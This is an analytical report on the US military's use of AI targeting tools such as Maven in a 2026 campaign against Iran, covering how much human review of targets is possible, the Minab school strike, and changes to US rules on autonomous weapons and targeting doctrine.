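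| Review time per target | Person-hours for 1,000 targets | Reviewers on duty at all times | People needed with 12-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 seconds | 19 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 minutes | 83 | 4 | 8 |
| 20 minutes | 333 | 14 | 28 |
| 1 hour | 1,000 | 42 | 84 |
| 4 hours | 4,000 | 167 | 334 |

Review time can also be calculated from the number of reviewers. Five reviewers on duty at all times could spend about seven minutes on each target, and 50 could spend 72 minutes. A large headquarters could plausibly find 50 qualified people, so the number of strikes alone cannot prove that the reviews were superficial.

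Reviewing targets in advance makes an even bigger difference. If staff had spread the work over the 30 days before the attack, two people could have spent 20 minutes on each target, at about 11 person-hours a day in total. Even four hours per target would have needed only 17 people working eight-hour days. The United States chose when to start this war and had studied Iran for decades, so most of the first day's targets were probably deliberate. The figure that drew the most alarm, 1,000 targets in a day, may therefore be the weakest evidence of hurried decisions. The main weakness of deliberate targeting is that even a careful review can be years out of date by the time of the strike. Early findings on the Minab school, which a US missile hit on the first day, point to old intelligence.

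Haste is a bigger danger with dynamic targets, for which Shanahan said the process from nomination to approval could take "single-digit minutes". Adding staff helps only up to a point. Four people can do 20 minutes of work on a launcher in five minutes, with one checking the video, another looking for nearby civilians and a lawyer following along. But the commander has only the time that remains to absorb their findings. A commander who had to approve 1,000 targets individually during a 16-hour day would have 58 seconds for each. In practice, the commander would have to approve many of them beforehand, approve them in groups, or delegate.

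The second week of March might therefore be more revealing than the first day. US forces were striking about 580 targets a day and had presumably used up many of their prepared targets. Reviewing each target for 20 minutes would have required only eight people on duty at all times. Outsiders would need to know how many of the 580 were dynamic, and how many minutes passed between each target's nomination and its approval.

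### Whether 20 people can do the work of 2,000

A widely repeated claim is that Maven lets 20 people do what once took 2,000. CSET repeats it in a 2026 study of military decision-support software and traces it to *Building the Tech Coalition*, an August 2024 report by its researcher Emelia Probasco. The claim concerns the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used Maven in the Scarlet Dragon series of exercises. According to the original assessment, which CSIS quotes, the corps matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell for urgent targets with roughly 20 people, whereas the earlier cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

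The claim comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, not from a count of the staff who worked on Iran. The comparison may also be uneven, because the 2003 figure seems to include people who supported the cell from outside. The 20 people in the exercise were the cell itself, and they too relied on others to operate drones, maintain databases and train the software. Exercises are also a lenient test of accuracy, because mislabelling a building in one harms nobody. The result is good evidence that Maven saves a great deal of labour, but the ratio of 100 to one is probably too high.

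Saving labour does not necessarily weaken human control. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said in March that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. In a ten-hour shift, that would leave 18 minutes for analysis. If Maven cut the gathering to half the shift, analysts would have five hours, enough to handle ten times as many targets and still spend two-thirds more time on each. Cukor's percentages are rough, and he has every reason to think well of the project, but this is the best argument for CSIS's view that Maven can speed up decisions without lowering their quality.

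The argument depends on commanders using some of the saved staff time for analysis. They could instead cut staff or strike more targets. If a cell of 20 people faced 1,000 new targets in a day, each member would have to work nearly 17 hours just to give every target 20 minutes of one person's time. Shanahan warned that if leaders press a command to find more and more targets, its staff may end up "rubber-stamping" them.

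### Whether people check the recommendations

Having enough time helps only if people use it to question the software. The best-known test of this in a military setting is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, published in 2024 by the political scientist Michael Horowitz and the researcher Lauren Kahn. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After answering, some participants received advice from either a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answers. Horowitz and Kahn also measured each person's knowledge of AI and experience with it.

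People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little about it were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and people's confidence in their own ability also affected how much they trusted the AI.

The participants were ordinary members of the public, and nobody would die if they were wrong. Targeting staff have training, colleagues and legal duties, which should make them more careful, but they also face fatigue, deadlines and commanders who want results, which may have the opposite effect. The Patriot crews of 2003 accepted a false label despite their professional training. The experiment therefore does not show how often Central Command's staff wrongly accepted a recommendation. Its most useful finding for the Pentagon is that a little familiarity with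 AI may be worse than none, which suggests that short introductory courses are not enough.

The Pentagon is expanding access to AI quickly. Stanley said he wanted to scale Maven-style, data-centred operations to more than three million users. GenAI.mil, the department's general-purpose AI platform, had 1.2 million users in May, but the department had trained just over 30,000 people on it, equal to about 2.5 percent of users. Most of those users do office work, and Maven's operators may well get much better training. But a force that expands access this quickly will have many members who know a little about AI.

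Weak checking leads to more wrongful strikes as the number of targets grows. If 5 percent of 1,000 recommended targets are wrong, there are 50 mistakes. Reviewers who catch 80 percent of them let ten through, and reviewers who catch 40 percent let 30 through. With ten times as many recommendations and equally careful reviewers, the number of wrongful strikes also rises tenfold. These rates are invented, but the Pentagon could measure the real ones by slipping known false targets into Maven during exercises and counting how many the staff reject. It could then repeat the test with less time per target. According to Just Security, a Senate bill called the WARP Act would require the Pentagon to study when AI improves human performance and when it makes it worse.

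Some defenders of these systems argue that AI need only make fewer mistakes than people do. Opinio Juris responds that people and software produce the result together, so their separate error rates are the wrong comparison. A program that is right 95 percent of the time may leave a headquarters worse off if its staff stop looking for the other 5 percent, or much better off if they use the time it saves to look harder.

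A bipartisan bill in Congress would, for five years, require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This is a sensible safeguard against computer-vision errors, because a person or a different kind of intelligence may show that a supposed launcher is a lorry. It would work less well against an old database entry written by people, since that entry would count as a non-AI source.

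### The official position and the September hearing

Cooper stated the official position on 11 March, saying that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and when to shoot. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has also reminded Congress of the policy on human judgment, while telling senators that the AI advantage extends to "targeting cycles", according to Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026).

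The public accounts of Maven all describe a human in the loop, with a person who approves the target and a person who sends the order, so they are consistent with Cooper's statement. But that statement would be true whether a commander spent an hour on a target or 20 seconds. RUSI concluded that the degree of human oversight in Iran "remains unclear". Feldstein asked how much time a meaningful review takes, whether 70 seconds or a couple of minutes, and how closely reviewers need to examine the way the system produced a target. Amy McAuliffe, a former senior CIA official on the same panel, said that faster and more dynamic targeting makes it harder to be certain who the target is and to limit harm to bystanders.

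Feldstein was also one of five witnesses at a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, hosted by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives that holds hearings but does not write laws. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI has shaped (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This criticism goes further than the usual demand for a human in the loop, because it applies even if everything Cooper said is true.

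The other witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston, according to the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). In June, Human Rights Watch had already raised a broad concern in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) about armed forces using AI to help choose targets and the level of force, and to judge how much an attack's likely civilian toll should count. Staff make many of those judgments well before anyone gives final approval.

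The witnesses had no inside knowledge of Central Command's reviews, so they warned about what is likely to happen under pressure rather than what did happen in Iran. No one from the Pentagon or Palantir was on the witness list, so the commission could not ask the people who ran the campaign how long they spent on each dynamic target or how many of Maven's recommendations they rejected.

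## The strike on the Minab school

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the campaign, a US Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The attack killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Much more is publicly known about the history of this target than about the others. The building was on a US target list, and leaks from the investigation show how it could stay there despite several rounds of human review.

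### The attack and the number of dead

It was a Saturday, a school day in Iran, and the US and Israeli strikes had begun about an hour earlier. Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* includes an interview with Abdollah Karyanipak, who was waiting at the door for his two sons when a missile hit the school. He heard two more blasts five or ten seconds later. Both boys died. (A local media organisation with government ties was present at the interview.)

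Accounts differ on how many missiles hit the school and how much time passed between them. According to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), a UN fact-finding mission reported in September that two missiles hit a short time apart, and that the second killed many children who had moved to the upper floor. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes three strikes on the compound and says that the principal moved pupils to a prayer room after the first. If the missiles landed only seconds apart, nobody could have seen the first explosion and stopped the next missile. Someone watching might have been able to stop it if the children had time to move, but neither account establishes that anyone on the American side was watching.

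President Trump said on 7 March that Iran was responsible. The best-known video shows a Tomahawk missile hitting the naval base beside the school, and ProPublica noted that the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. The video does not prove by itself what hit the classrooms, but *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reports that a preliminary US assessment also found the United States at fault. The UN mission concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact". This means that someone aimed at the building, but it does not establish that they knew it was a school.

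Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. The most careful count is in Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*, for which the conflict-monitoring group spent months checking names. Iranian officials and state media gave higher figures, including one that Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore reported for CNN. The UN human rights chief gave another in March, in OHCHR's *Statement by UN Human Rights Chief Volker Türk* (2026).

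| Source | Deaths | Who the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| UN mission, in YAC News | At least 156 | Everyone |
| Airwars | 157 to 168 | Everyone; the 157 it has named include 123 children |
| OHCHR | 168 | Pupils, teachers, staff and others |
| Iranian state media, in Washington Post | At least 175 | Everyone |
| Iranian state media, in Cohen and colleagues | At least 182 | 168 children and 14 teachers |

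Sources give 168 both as the total number of dead and as the number of children killed, probably because someone confused the two. Airwars' upper limit suggests that 168 is the total. Some American accounts put the number of children killed at about 120. The blast also left some bodies unrecognisable. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026), an Associated Press reconstruction published by 95.5 WSB, attributes the lack of a complete list of the dead to the Pentagon's silence and Iran's political use of the attack.

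### How the building kept its military label

The school building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite pictures show that between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the building and the base, the watchtowers were removed, and the building got three public entrances. The school also got pink and blue walls and a sports pitch marked out on its paved yard. A play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017. The school was not a lawful target, although the base next door still was.

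The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, keeps the database that US commands use to develop targets. Each entry has a number and an agency responsible for keeping it up to date. A person familiar with the process told the Post that either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff was probably responsible for this entry, but it is not publicly known which.

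The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report on the investigators' findings. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry. The main database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years late.

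A U.S. Senate letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth describes the episode a little differently. It says that the analyst's concerns "were not heeded" and that the department kept revalidating the school as a target. This could mean that someone read the warning and dismissed it, which would be much worse than failing to see it. The Los Angeles Times account supports the explanation that the warning was not seen.

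The Decoder, citing the New York Times, says that the imagery was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, after the fence, the new entrances and the play area had appeared, so its age cannot fully explain the error. Either the reviewers missed these signs in the imagery, or they accepted the label without studying the imagery.

### The last reviews before the strike

Semafor's sources said the compound would have been a deliberate target, on a list the United States had compiled over decades. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that reviewers would have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the attack. If they noticed an anomaly, they would normally have asked for a computer-vision program to compare old and new satellite images. The sources were describing common practice and did not know whether anyone requested that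 comparison. One weakness of this procedure is that the program that could find a change runs only after a person suspects one.

US doctrine also includes target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used this check.

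Military lawyers also review targets. Just Security points out that a lawyer working from the DIA's label would not have found the mistake, and neither would the commander who gave the approval. An analyst, a lawyer and a general may well have all approved this target in the proper order, each relying on the same wrong database entry. Admiral Cooper's assurance that humans make the final decisions would then be true of Minab, but human approval would have protected nobody there.

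Cohen's later CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*, is more damaging. It says that databases carried warnings that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date, but senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Two sources said they did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike* adds that analysts had been unable to update all the information in time.

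These sources are anonymous, and the warnings they describe concerned the age of the data, not a school. But if they are right, the commanders knew that their information was unreliable and could simply have left the entries with warnings off the first day's list until someone had looked at recent pictures. Surprise may be a good reason to hit a missile launcher or a ship in port immediately, but it's a much weaker reason to hit a fixed building that nobody has checked for years.

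### An investigation that stays unpublished

The Pentagon announced a formal investigation in March and assigned it to a general from outside Central Command. The investigator submitted a report in April, according to members of Congress, and Central Command has held it since. Senators demanded the complete, unredacted report in a letter dated 13 July (U.S. Senate, 2026; Stewart and Ali, 2026). The Pentagon appears not to have published the findings since then.

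CNN's sources also said that the Pentagon had not ordered the third stage of its usual damage assessment, in which DIA analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. They called this unprecedented for such a notable strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage, and that the report needed more work because the failures went back years and involved several layers of the system. That plausibly explains a delay, but it hardly justifies withholding even an unclassified summary. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military almost immediately had evidence that the school site had been struck.

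In late June Trump still said, "I don't think it was us." He later conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but doubted that there could be a conclusive report.

### Whether AI had a part

Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that the strike probably reflected a "common — but sometimes devastating — human error", and that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. Good evidence supports their account of how the mistake began. The military label was correct when the building belonged to the base, but went out of date before Project Maven began in 2017. People then missed the changes or failed to pass them on. A former senior defence official told the Post that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a target list.

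Semafor's sources went further and said that AI would probably have avoided the error. The school was easy to find online, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag suspicious entries for people to check. Software could probably do this, but Central Command was already using advanced AI tools in this campaign, and whatever checks it ran with them did not prevent the strike on the school.

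AI may have contributed to the strike. The Post reported that Maven identified targets for the operation, supplied precise coordinates and ranked targets by importance. If the DIA's entry went into Maven, the software could have passed on the old mistake as if it were new analysis. Just Security raises this possibility, and says that investigators were examining whether AI-assisted tools had repeated the old classification or failed to flag it. Neither account documents that Maven recommended the school. CNN reported in March that Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated DIA information, but did not identify the software that Central Command's officers used.

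In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), Marta Bo, an international law researcher in The Hague, considered Claude unlikely to have been the primary cause of the strike. Her judgment relied on press reports from the first weeks of the investigation. Semafor's much firmer headline, from the same month, relied on the outlet's own interviews with former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. The early evidence showed that the target did not originate with AI, but it could not rule out that AI contributed to its approval.

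Critics have a stronger argument about speed. Three people familiar with US vetting told the Post that, given the campaign's speed and scale, older targets may not have received an updated check. Another said that the volume of targets could have overwhelmed the DIA analysts working with Central Command. A school could therefore be struck even though no program had selected it, because software let a headquarters prepare more strikes than its analysts could verify.

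Commanders still chose that pace. They had weeks to prepare, and they could have struck fewer targets on the first day. If CNN's account is right, Minab is also a poor example of automation bias, since the databases contained a warning and people overrode it. An AI system that produced more warnings would help only if staff had to resolve each one before the strike.

### The cuts to civilian-harm staff

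The Daily Beast, citing Politico, reported that Hegseth had cut the staff of Pentagon oversight offices by up to 90 percent, which is the figure for the worst-hit office, not for all of them. The main concern in the article was that the cuts would hamper the investigation of the strike. The claim that the cuts helped cause the strike needs more evidence.

A connection is plausible. Human Rights Watch's *Iran*, a statement from March 2026, describes improvements that US forces had made in recent years, including drawing on several intelligence sources and having teams advise on the civilian environment. Someone whose job is to ask who lives and works around a naval base is more likely than a planner looking for military buildings to notice a playground beside it. Human Rights Watch concluded that if changes to the process had reduced oversight, that would suggest a breakdown in these safeguards.

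The cuts cannot explain the original error, because the analyst's note went astray in 2019 and Hegseth took office in January 2025. Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's first director, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people for the work. But he saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. The cuts may have removed people who would have caught the mistake in the last weeks before the strike. To establish that, the Pentagon would have to disclose who used to review such lists for civilian harm and whether anyone did so for Minab.

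### Whether the strike was unlawful

The legal assessments agree that the attackers probably failed in their duty to do everything feasible to verify the target. Sarah Yager, Human Rights Watch's Washington director, said the findings "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". The target was a fixed building that the United States could photograph from space, and the signs of a school had been visible for years. Unlike a crew with one minute to identify an aircraft, planners who worked from a list compiled over decades can't argue that they had no time to check.

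They disagree more about whether the strike was a war crime. Human Rights Watch says a war crime requires criminal intent, which includes recklessness, and asks what those responsible knew or should have known about the school. Bo accepts that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but argues that a gross failure can be evidence of intent or recklessness. She argues that the failure at Minab was so apparent that it would be hard to deny that the targeting staff at least consciously accepted the risk.

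Just Security is more doubtful, because under the treaty of the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined, prosecutors would ordinarily have to prove intent and knowledge, and gross negligence is not enough. The US position also allows for a reasonable, good-faith belief that a target is lawful. Just Security considers dereliction of duty under US military law a more realistic charge, because prosecutors would need to show only that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and failed to perform it.

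That analysis relied on the preliminary findings, in which nobody in the chain appeared to have known about the school. CNN's report of bypassed warnings strengthens the case for recklessness, since a commander who sets aside a warning about old data has knowingly taken a risk. It does not prove that the commander knew children were in the building. In September the UN mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in another strike the same day. That is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires.

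The use of software would complicate a prosecution, but it would not remove anyone's duties. Bo says that systems like Maven can flag the age of data and prompt users to verify it, so failing to set up those functions properly would itself breach the duty of precaution. But it may be hard to reconstruct how such a system reached a recommendation. Investigators would need a record of what the software displayed about the school, which warnings the staff saw, and who decided to proceed.

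## Changes to the US rules on autonomous weapons and targeting

The Pentagon writes its own procedures for weapons and targeting and can mostly change them without asking Congress. Whoever approved the strike on the Minab school worked under these procedures. Directive 3000.09 sets the rules for autonomous weapons, and the manual *Joint Targeting* guides the staffs who choose targets. In 2026 the Pentagon revised the manual without publishing the new version, and President Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive. There is no public evidence that either step has taken a decision to attack away from a person, but the directive never guaranteed that a person would make each of those decisions.

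### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* includes some conditions on design. It calls for controls that trained operators can easily understand and that clearly show which actions the operator performs and which the weapon performs. The relevant staff must be able to audit and explain the weapon's technology and data. Designers must protect the weapon against tampering and hacking.

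Developers then have to test the weapon. Under the 2012 version, testing was meant to "ensure" that weapons were robust enough to minimise failures, while the 2023 version requires "sufficient confidence" that they are. Human Rights Watch considers the new wording weaker. It is also more realistic, since no test can rule out failure, but it gives officials more room to decide that they have tested enough.

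The 2023 version also changed the kind of failure that testers look for. An "unintended engagement" used to mean force that harmed people or damaged objects the operators had not meant to target. It now means force used against such people or objects. If a drone hits a lorry that was its intended target and also kills people at a bus stop beside it, the old definition arguably covered their deaths, but the new one may not. A Pentagon official told campaigners that the department had meant to broaden the definition.

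Senior officials must also approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. If its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets later change substantially, it needs a new review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are the supervised defensive weapons described earlier, such as a ship's gun that shoots down missiles. Senior officials can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". Congress's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires the defense secretary to give notice of such waivers.

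The review's effect is hard to judge. In March 2019, more than six years after the directive's first version, a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. Officials have been less forthcoming since the 2023 revision. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* reports that the department declined for months to answer questions about particular weapons, although one senior official said the process had started.

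The Pentagon's classification of a weapon largely determines whether it needs the review. Just Security reports that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, but that forces field them as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". The military can field such a weapon without a senior review. If commanders later wanted to use its autonomous mode, the directive would require a review, but outsiders could not know whether it had taken place.

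### No ban, and no rule that a person must approve each strike

Many people, including senior officers, have believed that the directive bans autonomous weapons or requires a person to approve every attack. Colonel Marc Pelini, then an official in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said in 2021 that existing policy required a human to authorise the engagement at some point. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls him "simply wrong", because neither the directive nor any other department policy contained that requirement. General Mike Murray, who led Army Futures Command, said something similar to Pelini that year about attacks on people.

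Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office worked on the 2023 revision, told reporters at the time that "the directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," according to Breaking Defense. It permits even a weapon that seeks out and attacks people, if the weapon passes the senior review. The directive binds only the Defense Department, so it does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones extensively.

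In June 2026 a Pentagon official repeated this misunderstanding, telling NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive does not require a human in the loop, and the department's practice also contradicts the claim. Kathleen Hicks, who signed the 2023 version as deputy defense secretary, said the department had been using autonomous weapons for decades, and gave the automatic Phalanx gun as an example.

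The official may have meant only that a person always decides to switch the weapon on. If so, the claim is true, but it would also be true of the ten drones that reportedly searched for soldiers near Chasiv Yar.

The Pentagon's rewrite could weaken the existing safeguards by shortening the testing, widening the exemptions, making waivers easier to get or dropping the phrase about human judgment. None of these changes would make a new type of weapon legal, because the Pentagon has no ban on autonomous weapons to lift.

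### The unpublished targeting doctrine

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum urging the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. In March his deputy, Steve Feinberg, announced plans to make Maven a "program of record", a status that would give it stable funding, Bloomberg Government reported.

The change that bears most directly on human control came in April, when the Pentagon approved a new edition of *Joint Targeting*. The public learned of it on 25 June, when Bloomberg reported on internal documents. The doctrine envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" as an evolution from today's human-in-the-loop systems. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026), an article on a software company's blog, quotes the phrase from Bloomberg's report.

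The document is unreleased but probably not classified as a whole. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), a summary of Bloomberg's report for a newspaper in Benin, describes it as an internal document that the Pentagon has not officially published. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy*, a chart from March 2025, links to the edition then in force, which people with a military access card could open. The chart provides no links for publications with classified appendices.

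The Joint Staff has withheld unclassified doctrine before. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that it had restricted a new, unclassified manual on space operations to the Defense Department. Earlier editions had all been public. The new targeting manual has probably been restricted in the same way, though it could have a classified appendix.

The latest publicly available edition, from 2018, divides targeting into six phases, with target development in the second, the commander's decision in the fourth and the execution of the attack in the fifth. According to Amoussou, a human operator initiates each action under the existing rules, whereas the new text describes systems in which AI could start certain steps under human supervision.

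The published phrase could mean that the software may initiate only the second phase, or the fifth as well. If it may initiate only the second, it could send a surveillance drone to look at a suspicious vehicle and open a file on it. Analysts would lose some influence over which targets come up, but a commander would still decide whether to attack. If the software may also initiate the fifth phase, it could assign a weapon and start the attack while a person watched, ready to cancel it. That would be a change from a human in the loop to a human on the loop for the use of force itself.

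Wondrasek assumes the second reading and writes that the sentence "ends the assumption that a human always pulls the trigger". This goes too far. The doctrine describes systems that the armed forces might use, but does not give permission to use them. The directive has also allowed human-on-the-loop operation of weapons since 2012, subject to review. The newer part of the doctrine is that it applies human-on-the-loop operation to targeting in general, including headquarters software that the directive does not cover.

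Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), also based on Western reporting of the documents, makes the stronger claim that the speed of future wars and adversaries' success with AI may require the US military to start using fully autonomous systems. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with an interest in making American policy look reckless, so this claim needs to be checked against the text of the documents. It is plausible, though, since Ukrainian officials have publicly made the same argument.

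According to Wondrasek, the doctrine also acknowledges that AI "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, but offers no ethical guidelines. It includes material on reducing civilian harm, which the Pentagon approved weeks after announcing the Minab investigation. The Joint Staff told Bloomberg that the revision had taken several years, so the timing is not evidence that Minab prompted it.

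A defence official told Bloomberg that the AI tools the Pentagon now uses do not select and strike targets autonomously, and that military leaders keep control of each engagement. The disputed sentence concerns future tools, so it and the official's statement can both be accurate. The Pentagon could settle much of the dispute by publishing the paragraph that contains the sentence. That would not reveal any target or weapon, and the 2018 edition set a precedent for it.

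### What Trump, Hegseth and Bradley said

Trump told Time magazine in early April that a human would always make lethal decisions, according to Good Morning America. Hegseth told a Senate committee that AI was not making lethal decisions, CNN reported in May. Neither mentioned publicly that the department was approving a doctrine that envisaged a larger role for AI.

Hegseth's statement is consistent with what is known about Maven, but it does not show how well commanders can check what they approve. The same is true of Admiral Cooper's assurance about Iran. Hegseth was also describing current practice and did not commit the department to keeping it.

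Associated Press' *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (late May 2026) reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, urged great care with battlefield AI. His caution carries weight because he has little reason to resist the technology. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which the Pentagon set up to develop autonomous weapons, has its offices with his command.

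Hegseth was addressing who decides, while caution like Bradley's concerns how fast to adopt tools that influence the decision, so the two men did not strictly contradict each other. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, was much blunter about speed, telling CNN that the present approach was to "sprint as fast as we can with scissors".

### Memorandum 11 and the overdue directive

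On 5 June Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced the Biden administration's main policy on AI in national security. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. It also told agencies to speed up their use of AI by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", without naming the barriers.

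Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the memorandum as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. This is a fair description of the memorandum's priorities. It mentions human oversight only once, to criticize America's competitors for neglecting it. Its accountability section makes commanders answerable for protecting free speech, privacy and civil liberties, but does not mention attacks on the wrong people.

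Other parts of the memorandum would support fairly strict rules. The updated directive must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", and the chain of command is defined as a succession of individuals. AI systems must also be controllable, meaning that someone can monitor what they do and "take corrective action as needed". A drone that flies without a data link, like those in Kokhanovskyy's account, would seem to fail this test. But the Pentagon could argue that correcting the software before the next flight also counts as corrective action.

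The deadline fell on about 3 September. Just Security described the update as pending in late July. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive by early December, and no public account describes one. The department may be late, or it may have issued new rules internally. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex on sensitive issues within the same 90 days, so some of the new guidance may never become public.

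Revising the policy without announcing it would depart from past practice. In 2012 the United States became the first country to publish such a detailed policy on autonomous weapons. The department announced the January 2023 revision on the day it took effect, and an official article, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), explained that the core was unchanged. The 2023 text remains the best public guide to the American rules, but since September nobody outside the government has known for sure whether it is still current.

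Annual reviews could make the policy better or worse. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology may be outdated six months later, which is a reason to review it often. Horowitz was not especially worried about the rewrite, because he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons. Soldiers have good reason to avoid a drone that might attack them, but less direct reason to worry about one that is reliable near their own side and unreliable near a village.

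### Gallego's questions

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum. The letter, Gallego (2026), asked for answers to six questions by 26 June:

1. How would the new directive prevent friendly-fire incidents, including those caused by the recommendations of decision-support systems?
2. Had the Pentagon assessed whether adversaries would use incidents with autonomous weapons to undermine American access to allied territory?
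3. How was it balancing rapid adoption against the danger that an adversary would manipulate the weapons?
4. What protected civilians in the countries that host US forces?
5. Had the Pentagon briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and how often?
6. Which staff were responsible for reducing civilian harm, and did the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group have any?

The second and third questions raise the danger that an enemy who learned what a weapon's software looks for could place decoys near an allied town so that the weapon strikes there by mistake. The ally might then close its bases or airspace to US forces. This tactic would take the enemy little effort, and hasty testing would make it easier.

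Gallego asked in the introduction to his letter about any revision that limits commanders' ability to exercise human judgment, but none of his six questions covers whether a person must approve each attack. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* made the letter public, and Gallego told NOTUS the following week that he had not heard back from Hegseth's office.

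### The bills in Congress

Both chambers of Congress responded through the defence authorisation act for 2027, the annual law that sets military policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version in June by 18 votes to 9. Much of the section on autonomous weapons came from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a bill that would put the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and require systems that let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and end an attack. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of target, and the Pentagon would have to keep a register of failures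 and near misses. The bill would also ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The same text encourages the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so it would regulate autonomous weapons without discouraging them. It also relies on an office for testing, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, say that this language, which Senator Mark Kelly helped to write, would effectively override Trump's memorandum by blocking the removal of humans from the "kill chain". The bill would do less than that, because autonomous weapons are already permissible under the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the bill does not specify how much judgment is appropriate. It would mainly stop the Pentagon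 from dropping the standard by issuing a new directive.

The requirement that operators can intervene would probably matter more. Read literally, it would rule out weapons that have no communications link while they search for targets. Jamming has made such weapons attractive in Ukraine. The Pentagon would surely argue for a looser reading, under which a timer that ends the mission might be enough. Under any reading, the record of target selection would be valuable after a strike like the one at Minab, because investigators could see what the software had displayed, provided that the rule covered the software at headquarters.

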